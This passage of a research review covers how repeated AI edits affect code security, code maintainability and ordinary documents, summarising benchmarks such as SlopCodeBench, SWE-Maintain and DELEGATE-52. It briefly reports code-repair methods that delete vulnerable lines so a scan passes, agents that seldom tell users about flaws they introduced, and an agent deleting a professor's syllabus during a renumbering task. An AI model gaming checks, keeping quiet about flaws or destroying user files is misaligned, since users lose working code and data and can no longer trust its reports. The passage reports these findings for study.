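Using the same scanner to direct repairs and then judge them can overstate the gains. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of this research, describes a repair method that appeared to improve GPT-4's results by 32.7 percentage points when measured with the scanner Bandit, but by only 10.2 points when measured with a second scanner, CodeQL. The review also cites evidence that some methods for producing secure code often just delete the vulnerable lines, which can pass a scan while removing something the user needed.

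Tests that attack the program are harder to satisfy in this way. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that reporting failed security tests to a model helped it repair some faulty programs, but that no number of repeats helped with flaws that the visible tests did not expose.

### Single files and whole projects

In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) studied how the amount of code affects repair. ChatGPT wrote several versions of a web application for university courses, in PHP, JavaScript and Python. Their vulnerabilities included a default administrator password and a flaw that let one student edit another's posts. In each round, a model wrote a report on a vulnerability and changed the code. Cheng then reran the functional tests and an attack on that vulnerability, and counted the repair as successful only if the application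 still worked and the attack failed.

Repeated repair could produce more secure and working code than a single attempt. The benefit was clearest for individual files, smaller for groups of related functions and uneven for whole projects. Even a detailed, useful report of the problem did not guarantee success.

One explanation is that a security rule in a project often depends on several files. To stop students from editing each other's posts, the model has to find where the application stores a student's identity, which roles may edit posts and whether another page also allows editing. However, the amount of code wasn't the only difference, because each project had six to nine known vulnerabilities while each file had one. All the versions implement the same application, so it's uncertain how far the result applies to others.

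*PRECEPT* (2026) gives some support for the explanation. It had a coding agent build up written principles from its past security failures, but on tasks from real projects, these did not make the agent's code significantly more secure. General principles can't supply knowledge of how a particular project enforces security, such as the permission rules of the Wagtail publishing system, and about half of the 30 tasks the researchers examined required such knowledge.

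### How newer agents copy old flaws

The most relevant evidence on the models of late 2026 concerns a single edit. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a flaw in existing code makes an agent more likely to write a similar one.

The researchers removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project where there had once been a memory error, and asked an agent to write the missing piece. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary protection, such as a check on the size of the input. The researchers built 20 such pairs, ran each version five times per agent, and then fed the finished program an input known to trigger the original error.

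All five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code less often when there was insecure code nearby, with an average drop of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell the most, from 91% to 42%. Success means only that the project compiled and did not crash on one input, so the true rates of correct and secure code may be lower.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a similar result for other models, which recognised 70 of 89 of their own programs as vulnerable. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents why they had written the code that way, at least three quarters of the answers cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. The agents rarely mentioned the danger unless someone asked. Claude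 Opus 5.5 flagged 11.8% of its vulnerable code to the user, and GPT-6 Astra flagged none.

Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. The average gap of 35.4 points came from prompts with no instructions about style or security. Instructions to follow the project's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points, depending on the agent. Warnings about copying bugs or general reminders about security narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points.

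This suggests how damage could build up over many rounds. If one edit removes a protection or adds a vulnerable function, later edits may copy the flaw, much as GPT-4o continued to build unsafe queries after round 2 in the database example. Copying can also improve security, because a sound project gives the agent good examples to follow. In a separate experiment with 96 web-application tasks, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure code by an average of 3.4 points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. Sun and colleagues did not run a chain of edits, so it is unknown which effect would be larger over time, or whether the agents would notice and repair the flaws they had copied.

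### Which requests put security at risk?

The evidence that AI revision makes code less secure is strongest when the model is asked to add features. Shukla and colleagues found the most vulnerabilities after feature requests, and Chen and colleagues found that these requests led to the largest share of revision chains that got worse. Rawal and colleagues found the biggest fall in secure results when users added functions step by step. Repeatedly asking older models for features without reviewing the results clearly produced more vulnerable programs, but it is less clear how many of the vulnerabilities arose because the code lost protections it already had.

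Requests for *speed* provide better evidence of such losses, because the program is supposed to do the same things as before. These requests caused the most critical flaws in Shukla and colleagues' experiment, and a memory or path check is an obvious thing to remove to save time. In Chen and colleagues' data, however, vague requests did more harm than requests for speed, so it is uncertain which of the two is riskier. It is also unclear whether *reorganising* code is risky. The refactoring conversations did little harm to security, but they consisted of only three requests.

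General requests for better security did the least harm in both ten-round experiments, but they still added flaws to code that had no known problem. When a tool or test identifies actual flaws, the repairs tend to do more good than harm for the first two or three rounds, and then the benefit levels off.

The amount of code changed only partly predicts how much security is lost. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the kinds of request that changed the most code also most often made it less secure. But among chains with the same kind of request, the amount of change correlated only very weakly with the loss of security (between 0.07 and 0.16). A request for new features and a request for speed can change the same number of lines but put different properties at risk.

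## Does agent-written code become harder to build on?

Code usually becomes messier as agents keep extending it, and agents do worse when building on their own earlier code than on code written by a project's developers. Most of that difference seems to come from uncorrected mistakes from earlier rounds. There is little evidence so far that messy structure itself makes capable agents fail, but the experiments were short and mostly used small programs.

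An agent's earlier work can cause trouble later in two ways. *Code debt* is the extra difficulty of changing code that works but is badly organised. For example, if an agent copies the upload function's saving logic into five places, every later fix to that logic has to be made in all five. An *inherited test failure* is a test of earlier work that already fails when the next task starts. If the agent's support for PDF files never worked, for example, the next agent starts with a failing PDF test. Better organisation would reduce code debt, but an inherited failure would remain until the broken feature was repaired.

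### How SlopCodeBench measures messy code

*SlopCodeBench* (March 2026, revised in May) has agents write 36 programs from scratch and then extend them. Each program has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. One program is a code search tool. Its first version only has to find text and simple patterns in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have more to rewrite later.

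At each checkpoint, the agent starts a fresh conversation with the new requirements and its own earlier code. It never sees the tests. They check only the program's external behaviour, so the agent can organise the code in any way.

One of the benchmark's two measures of messiness uses *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function. It is roughly one plus the number of points where the code branches, so a function with one loop and two `if` statements has a complexity of 4. The more paths a function has, the harder it is to understand and test.

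*Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. Each function gets a "mass" that also takes account of its length:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the search tool has three functions, and an agent adds a feature by putting five new branches into the largest one.

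| Function | Complexity and lines before | Mass before | Complexity and lines after | Mass after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `load_rules` | 4, 16 lines | 16 | 4, 16 lines | 16 |
| `print_matches` | 3, 9 lines | 9 | 3, 9 lines | 9 |
| `find_matches` | 9, 25 lines | 45 | 14, 36 lines | 84 |
| Erosion | | 0 ÷ 70 = 0% | | 84 ÷ 109 = 77% |

If the agent had put four of the five branches in a new function, no function would have a complexity above 10 and erosion would still be zero. The example also shows that one modest edit near the threshold can change the score greatly, which is a weakness of the measure.

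The other measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that match one of 137 wasteful patterns or duplicate other code. A line that does both counts once. If a 200-line program has 30 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is (30 + 40 − 10) ÷ 200 = 30%.

### How the agents' programs changed

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the worst function in each program grew from 27.5 to 69.

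In a command-line tool for managing computing resources, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read the options that users type, but the last version used its own code, with separate branches for forms such as `--role admin` and `--role=admin`. Opus repeated this pair of branches for seven options instead of writing a shared function.

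Most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which increased by 96%, while wasteful patterns became only 0.3% more frequent per line. Newer models also duplicate code. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 chains of five requests on real Python libraries. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3. The share of chains containing a function that an agent had rewritten instead of reusing rose from 13.8% after the first request to 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely changed.

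A chain counts as duplicated from its first rewritten function onwards, so this rise doesn't show that agents duplicate more as a chain goes on. If 13.8% of the remaining chains gained a duplicate at each request, the total after five would be 1 − 0.862^5, or 52%. Other measures did get worse. Agents read 83.6% of the relevant library code at the first request but only 35.4% at the fifth. They read nearly all of the relevant functions they had written themselves, yet their reuse of those functions fell from 83.9% to 69.1%.

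### Scores that have hardly moved

No agent in the original *SlopCodeBench* experiments completed any of the 36 programs without failing a test along the way. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints under the strict rule, which requires the program to pass the tests for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones. A mistake at the second checkpoint can therefore make the program fail every later checkpoint until an agent fixes it. The "isolated" score ignores the earlier tests, and the "core" score counts only tests of the main functions in the current specification.

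Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's sponsors, had newer results on the leaderboard of its *SlopCode Bench* page by November 2026. "Effort" is the setting for how much reasoning the model does.

| Model and effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 76% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 49% | 32% |
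| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 66% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 47% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 50% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 67.9% | 79% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 56% | 16% |

The best strict score has risen by only three checkpoints out of 196 since GPT-5.5. The newest models don't consistently write cleaner code, and cleaner code doesn't reliably come with higher scores. GPT-6 Sol has the highest erosion in the table and the second-highest strict score. With more reasoning, Opus 5.5 wrote code with much less erosion but passed three fewer checkpoints. The leaderboard gives only averages for whole runs, so we can't tell whether the newer models' code degrades more slowly from one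 checkpoint to the next.

### Comparison with human repositories

For comparison, *SlopCodeBench* applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |
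| Growth in verbosity per step | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The difference in average erosion is large, and it doesn't depend on how popular the human projects were. Those with fewer than 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, averaged 33% erosion, and those with at least 10,000 averaged 37%. The gap in verbosity may be closing, since GPT-6 Astra's 16% is below the human average.

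The growth rates are harder to compare. An agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a whole set of features to a small, new program, while a human project's step is the interval between two sampled commits, which may change only a tiny part of a large codebase. Agents' code could therefore erode faster per step just because each step adds proportionally more code. The human sample also includes only projects that lasted long enough to have a history, whereas the benchmark includes every program an agent started.

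High scores do not always mean that code has been neglected. The machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 45%, higher than the agents' average, largely because it has a separate implementation for each family of models. Researchers have to observe someone extending agent-written code to find out whether it is harder to build on.

### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, published in October 2026, makes this comparison with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-task sequences taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code in which the developers did the earlier tasks and once from code in which the agent did them itself. Both runs use the same task, agent and hidden tests, so a consistent difference between them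 must come from the earlier changes.

The researchers first replayed the developers' own changes to check that, after each one, the code passed the tests of all earlier tasks. They left out old tests if the developers had later changed the required behaviour on purpose. They then ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with each of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

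Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss appeared in all ten combinations of system and model. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because on the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. When the earlier tests also had to pass, the loss was 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%.

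The researchers then split the pairs by whether the agent's own code failed an earlier test before the new task began. "Clean finish" in the table means the final code passed the new task's tests and all earlier tests.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Clean finish from developers' code | Clean finish from own code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
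| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed earlier tests, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. That rate is low partly by definition, because the agent has to repair the old failure for every test to pass, even though nobody has asked for the repair and the agent can't see the tests. But these cases also account for about nine tenths of the loss on new tasks, where old failures don't count against the agent.

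The researchers also narrowed the cases where the earlier tests passed, removing 10 tasks that the agent had already completed by accident and 18 that they couldn't check. In the remaining 619, agents finished cleanly 2.7 points more often when building on their own code than on the developers' code (interval −0.5 to +6.1). Building on their own code is therefore unlikely to lower agents' average rate of clean finishes in this group by more than half a point.

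### What the inherited failures were

Agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so most inherited failures probably came from requests that an agent had never fulfilled rather than from working behaviour that it later broke. Wang and colleagues similarly found far more inherited mistakes than true regressions in chains of up to ten stages.

In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had made no valid change in the previous task. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. In another 26%, the tests used names or function signatures that the agent's code didn't have. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because a test written for the developers' code can fail if the agent chose another name for the same function. The cause of the remaining 9% was unclear. The loss on new tasks was still 4.4 points when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, so mismatched names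 can't explain all of it.

In one case, Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function to a library that reads patches, which are files that list changes to a program. The function had to read a patch from a piece of text. The library's developers had wrapped the text so that the existing parser could read it like a file. The agent instead split the text into lines, which removed the line-ending characters, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text. The agent used the developers' method and passed when it started from their code, but it copied its own faulty method and failed again when it started from its own code. Sun and colleagues found a similar tendency to copy nearby mistakes when agents wrote code with security flaws.

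However, inherited failures may not be the only cause of the 7.6-point loss in this group. Code that fails tests may also be badly organised, and this comparison can't separate the two causes. The evidence against code debt comes mainly from the clean group, where there are no inherited failures and the disadvantage disappears.

That group contains easier cases. Even when agents started from the developers' code, they finished 54.3% of its tasks cleanly, compared with 23.7% in the other group. This doesn't directly favour the agents' code, because each comparison uses the same tasks on both sides. But the result applies only to the roughly one-third of cases in which the agent had understood the project well enough to pass every earlier test. In those cases, its changes may have been much like the developers' own. If agents write their most awkward code when they struggle, the clean group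 excludes much of that code because it also fails a test.

### When the tests pass but the behaviour has changed

Another experiment found a disadvantage to agent-written code even when it passed the existing tests. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took tasks from four existing benchmarks and deleted the bodies of the functions involved in each task. An agent rewrote the functions, and the researchers kept only versions that passed the project's existing tests. The same agent then did the original task twice, once on its own version of the code and once on the developers' version.

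We can compare the four models, all from 2025 or early 2026, on the 406 tasks for which every model produced a usable version. We calculate from the published results that the share of tasks solved was lower on agent-written code by 6.2 percentage points for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 and by 9.6 points for GLM 4.7, while GPT-5 showed no difference. The average loss was 5.5 points, and it was larger for tasks that reorganised code (8.2 points) than for bug fixes (4.1).

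Ordinary signs of messy code did not explain the gap. Patel and colleagues found that, in the cases where only one of the two versions led to success, neither cyclomatic complexity nor three other measures of the starting code predicted which one it was. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checks its input or handles errors. When it had, the odds that only the developers' version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

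For example, a developer might write `settings.timeout`, which raises an error if the setting is missing. An agent might write `getattr(settings, "timeout", None)`, which returns an empty value instead. If every test supplies a timeout, both versions pass. But if the next task adds code that relies on the error, it will work only with the developer's version. This difference is an unwritten property that a count of branches or failed tests would not show.

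This explains only part of the gap. When an AI model traced individual failures, it linked only about a fifth of them directly to the changed behaviour. The same model also labelled the changes in behaviour, though a second model gave similar results and the researchers checked a sample of 50.

The design may also make agents' code look worse than it is. Patel and colleagues excluded versions that already passed the tests for the next task. This keeps the two tasks separate but removes cases where the agent's rewrite happened to be better than the developers' original. The models may remember some of the original code from training, which would make that code easier to work with.

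On the other hand, the agents in this experiment had rewritten the same functions that the next task would change. In SWE-Maintain, the earlier changes were sometimes in other parts of the program, and 55 of the 200 later tasks didn't depend on them. An agent that rarely returns to its own code has fewer chances to run into hidden faults in it, so the two results are compatible. Agent-written code that passes the tests may be a good starting point on average, but it can still cause problems when a later task depends on behaviour that the tests don't cover.

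The scheduling library described earlier, where the agent's omission caused failures two tasks later, comes from SWE-Maintain. Of the 619 clean cases, 36 ended cleanly only when work started from the developers' code, while 53 did so only when it started from the agent's.

### Does messy structure make agents fail?

*SlopCodeBench* found almost no correlation (−0.018) between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next. If eroded code were harder for agents to extend, more erosion should predict a lower pass rate. Changing the complexity threshold or the weight given to length didn't produce a strong correlation either. The number of lines was a better predictor, at −0.21, but longer programs also tend to have more requirements.

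A correlation near zero does not rule out an effect. A demanding program may need complex functions and also have difficult tests, and a strong model may succeed with code on which a weaker one would fail. A better experiment is to change the code's structure deliberately.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave agents complexity measurements while they worked on 35 of the SlopCodeBench programs. It used four recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. After every step in which the agent changed code, a tool listed any changed function with a complexity above 6, with an instruction to simplify it. In the control runs, agents received the same instructions without the measurements.

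The measurements almost eliminated erosion. In the control runs, it ended at 43% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 53% for GLM-5.3 Flash, 70% for GPT-6 Luna and only 5% for Haiku 5.5. With the measurements, average erosion stayed at or below 2.2% at every checkpoint. Yet the final programs did not pass more hidden tests. When agents also received reports on code that their own tests didn't run, their programs passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests than in the control runs (interval −3.6 to +0.1). A second analysis suggested that this small loss was real. On two other benchmarks, results improved by about 3 points on average, but the intervals again included zero.

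This is strong evidence that high erosion scores were not causing many of the failures in these programs. It is weaker evidence about good design, because an agent can bring a function under the limit by moving part of it into a helper function that nothing else uses, which leaves the program's logic as complicated as before. When Chapados and colleagues merged such helpers back into the functions that called them for three of the models, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained. The total number of branches did fall by 14–21%, so the agents also simplified some code.

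Chapados and colleagues also point out that many failures come from misread requirements or forgotten edge cases, which can occur in very simple functions. They still expect structure to matter more in larger programs, where an agent can't read everything before making a change.

An experiment with larger programs found no effect on success either. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared clean and messy versions of six projects, most with between 26,000 and 137,000 lines of code. The two versions of each project did the same things. For three projects, AI agents had made the messy version by degrading clean code, and for the other three they had made the clean version by tidying messy code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

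The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean code and 92.1% on the messy code. Both authors work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness, so they had no commercial reason to prefer this result. But with pass rates above 90%, clean code had little room to improve them. Each attempt also covered only one task, so the experiment could not show whether small difficulties build up from one task to the next.

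Code structure may matter more for weaker models. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), models reorganised files with healthy or unhealthy maintainability scores. One Qwen model's changes passed the tests for 80.7% of healthy files and 72.2% of unhealthy ones. All five medium-sized models broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code. For Claude Sonnet, the pass rates were 86.8% and 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The healthy and unhealthy files were different programs, so the unhealthy programs may have performed harder tasks.

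### More work for the same result

Messy code may make agents do more work even when they still complete their tasks. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, Sonnet 4.6 read 7% less text on the clean versions, measured in tokens, the small units in which models process text. It also went back 34% less often to files it had already edited. In one project, the messy version handled its many types of instruction in two functions of several hundred lines each. The clean version split each of these functions into about ten named ones. One task took 35% less input in the clean version because the agent could search for the right function by name.

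Agents used less input on the clean version in 16 of the 27 tasks designed to involve messy code, and more in the other 11. When the tidying spread the logic over many small functions without making it easier to find, agents had more places to read.

In *SlopCodeBench*, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a program. The cost of the next checkpoint correlated only weakly with erosion (0.17) and much more strongly with the number of lines (0.50), so most of the increase may come from the programs getting longer. In SWE-Maintain, when agents finished cleanly from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens when building on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance. That comparison leaves out failures, so it doesn't measure the work agents wasted on tasks they couldn't complete.

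### Would longer projects change the answer?

SWE-Maintain gave code debt little time to build up. The median project had 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' median change affected 17 of them. When the agent began the third task, it had usually made only two small changes to a program that people had organised. The loss on new tasks grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third, but two measurements can't show whether it would keep growing, or whether the growth came from worse code structure or from more inherited failures.

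In SlopCodeBench, the agents designed the whole program and extended it up to seven times, so bad decisions had more time to cause problems. The agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start and 35.5% at the end. But the later requirements may have been harder, and no agent attempted them starting from a well-organised version of the same program. SlopCodeBench therefore shows a decline over longer series of changes but does not isolate the cause. SWE-Maintain isolates the effect of earlier changes, but only over very short series.

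The choice of models also matters. SWE-Maintain used fairly cheap models that failed most of the first tasks, so inherited failures were bound to be common. A stronger model would probably leave fewer of them, and code debt could then account for a larger share of the remaining difficulty. But stronger models may also work better with messy code, which would reduce the effect of code debt too.

So far, the evidence suggests that later failures come mainly from unrepaired mistakes, at least in small programs and over a few rounds. Chapados and colleagues propose testing longer projects with a benchmark of unseen specifications and long sequences of change requests, in which agents extend code written with and without feedback on its structure.

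## What happens to documents that are not programs?

Over a long series of edits, most models damage other kinds of document much more than they damage Python code. In the largest experiment, three of the best models of early 2026 lost about a quarter of the measured content of working documents over 20 edits. Most of the loss came from a few large failures, and it slowed as editing continued. The experiment was deliberately severe, and nobody appears to have published scores on it for the models of late 2026. In studies of single edits to Office files, newer agents usually leave the rest of the file alone but sometimes change things the request didn't mention.

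### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

Recipes and accounts don't come with tests, as programs often do, so to measure damage to them, researchers would normally have to pay experts to write a correct answer for every edit. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research avoided this with a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, that asks for edits that a second edit can undo.

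One of its documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. In a new session, with no record of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content counts as damage. Laban and colleagues call this pair of edits a *round trip*. The merged ledger, with any errors, is the starting point for the next round trip, which might convert the amounts to euros and back.

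The benchmark has 310 work environments, about six for each of 52 professional fields, which include crystallography, genealogy and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and 5 to 10 pairs of edits. It also has 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model doesn't need, to imitate a cluttered folder. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on ten round trips, or 20 edits, in each environment. Most environments had fewer than ten pairs, so the later round trips repeated earlier ones in a new order.

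After each round trip, the researchers calculated a *reconstruction score*. For every field, they wrote software that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with those of the original. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the text has disappeared.

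### Scores after 20 edits

All 19 models did worse as the edits accumulated, and their average score after 20 edits was about 50%. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
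| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The first round trip was a poor guide to the rest. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 began almost level and finished 16 points apart.

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Python was the only field where most models reached that level, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached it in 11 of the 52 fields. An analysis of GPT-5.2's single round trips suggests that models do better on repetitive, highly structured documents and worse on ordinary prose, although both effects were small.

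The Python result is compatible with the experiments in which agents kept breaking working Python code, because a round trip only requires the model to rearrange a program and put it back. It adds no new feature whose logic could conflict with the old behaviour.

Longer documents degraded more. In a separate test of GPT-5.4 in five fields, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 97.3% after the first round trip and 91.4% after the tenth. For documents of about 10,000 tokens, the scores were 90.1% and 59.9%. Laban and colleagues conclude that document length and the number of edits multiply each other's effects, but the gap would widen even if each document lost a constant share of its remaining content in every round trip. A loss of 2.7% each time would leave 76% after ten round trips, while a loss of 9.9% would leave 35%.

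The unneeded files also lowered the final scores. GPT-5.4 ended at 77.8% without them and 71.5% with them, although the difference after the first round trip was only 0.4 points. Removing the files raised the final scores of the three older GPT models in this comparison by between 3 and 8 points.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code, and all four did worse than without them. Their scores after 20 edits were an average of 6 points lower, and GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without. Tools might help if they let a model change one line without copying out the whole document, but these did not include one for replacing a passage in place. A model could write a script to do this, but in about half of its edits GPT-5.4 used only the tool that writes out a whole file.

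In a small trial with six photographs, nine image-editing models scored much lower, with none above 31% after 20 edits. These scores aren't comparable with those for text because they depend partly on exact pixels, and a model that has to turn autumn leaves green again can't recover their original shade.

### A few large failures

Individual documents rarely deteriorated as steadily as the averages suggest. Many round trips left a document almost unchanged, and then a single one lowered its score by 10 to 30 points or more. Laban and colleagues count any drop of at least 10 points in one round trip as a critical failure. These failures accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's losses and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

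Stronger models did better mainly because they had fewer of these failures and had them later. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had had at least one, compared with 55% of GPT-5.4's and 96% of GPT-4o's. Some large drops in the score may come from small mistakes, such as a syntax error that stops the scoring software from reading part of a file. But large losses also happen outside experiments. In November 2026, a law professor who had asked Claude to renumber some pages lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

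The kind of damage also varied with the strength of the model. In the 38 fields where a document consists of countable elements, such as ledger entries, the researchers compared the number of elements before and after editing. Missing elements accounted for 70–73% of the loss for two weak models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The rest came from content that was present but wrong. This method counts an invented entry that replaces a deleted one as an alteration, so it may exaggerate the contrast. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, deletion made up 28–43% of them for every model.

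Altered content is harder to notice than missing content. A ledger's owner can detect missing entries by counting, but an entry with the wrong amount looks like any other. Asking another model to look for the damage is not reliable either. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well edited documents matched their originals. Among documents that had kept roughly their original length, its ratings correlated only 0.47 with the reconstruction scores. Models used as judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals.

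### Why the loss slows down

GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the measured content in the first round trip, but only 0.8% of what was left in the tenth. If it had lost 5.7% of what remained every time, the formula for damage without repair would give a score of 0.943^10, or about 56%, after ten round trips. The observed score was 71.5%.

One cause is that the edits repeat. In 50 of the fields, Laban and colleagues compared the usual mixture of edits with ten repetitions of the same round trip. GPT-5.4's score fell from 94.7% after the first round trip to 66.9% after the tenth with the mixture, but only from 94.0% to 87.1% with repetition. The first of the repeated round trips did almost as much damage as the next nine together. The model may turn the document into a form it can reproduce reliably, much as the programs in Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiment often stopped changing. Someone whose requests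 are always new would benefit less from this, and Laban and colleagues expect that ten or more different edits per document would have produced larger losses.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the loss fell from 5.7% in the first round trip to 3.2% in the fifth, while nearly all the edits were still new. Differences between documents probably contribute too, because fragile documents, like fragile programs, tend to be damaged early. Damage may also make a document easier to edit. A ledger that has lost half its entries is shorter, and GPT-5.4 made fewer mistakes with short documents. The published results don't separate these two effects.

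Later round trips seem to repair little of the earlier damage. GPT-5.4's losses in individual round trips added up to an average of 32.7 points per run, but its final score was 28.5 points below the start. Later round trips therefore recovered only about 4 points, some of which may be scoring noise.

The loss continued in a longer run with the same pairs of edits, where GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% after 100. That is an average loss of about 0.5% of the remaining content per pair of edits, a tenth of the initial rate.

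### How closely does the test resemble real work?

Few people split a ledger into files, merge it, convert it to another currency and convert it back without looking at the result. A person would also usually keep a copy of the original ledger, so they wouldn't need to reconstruct it. Each of these edits affects much of the document, while many real requests concern a single sentence or figure. Laban and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks, so the scores don't show whether a bookkeeper would do better.

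The method also compares only the start and end of a round trip, so it can't show which of the two edits caused an error. A model can still get full marks if it does the first edit badly but in a way that is easy to reverse. An AI judge found that models had carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7% of the edits it examined. Incomplete edits are usually easier to undo, so some scores are probably too high.

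In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published on 15 May 2026, the researchers replied to public discussion of their results. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of delegation with little human checking between steps. They note that their tools were simple and that their score does not measure whether a model completed the task or satisfied the user. They stand by the main finding and put the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 edits, and at less than 1% on average for Python.

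Microsoft adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, but gives no measurements of such systems. The claim is plausible, since counting ledger entries would catch many deletions. However, a count would not catch a wrong amount, which is the more typical error for strong models.

The scores are also likely to be out of date. The final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, and the versions tested are 16 months apart.

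### Do agents leave the rest of an Office file alone?

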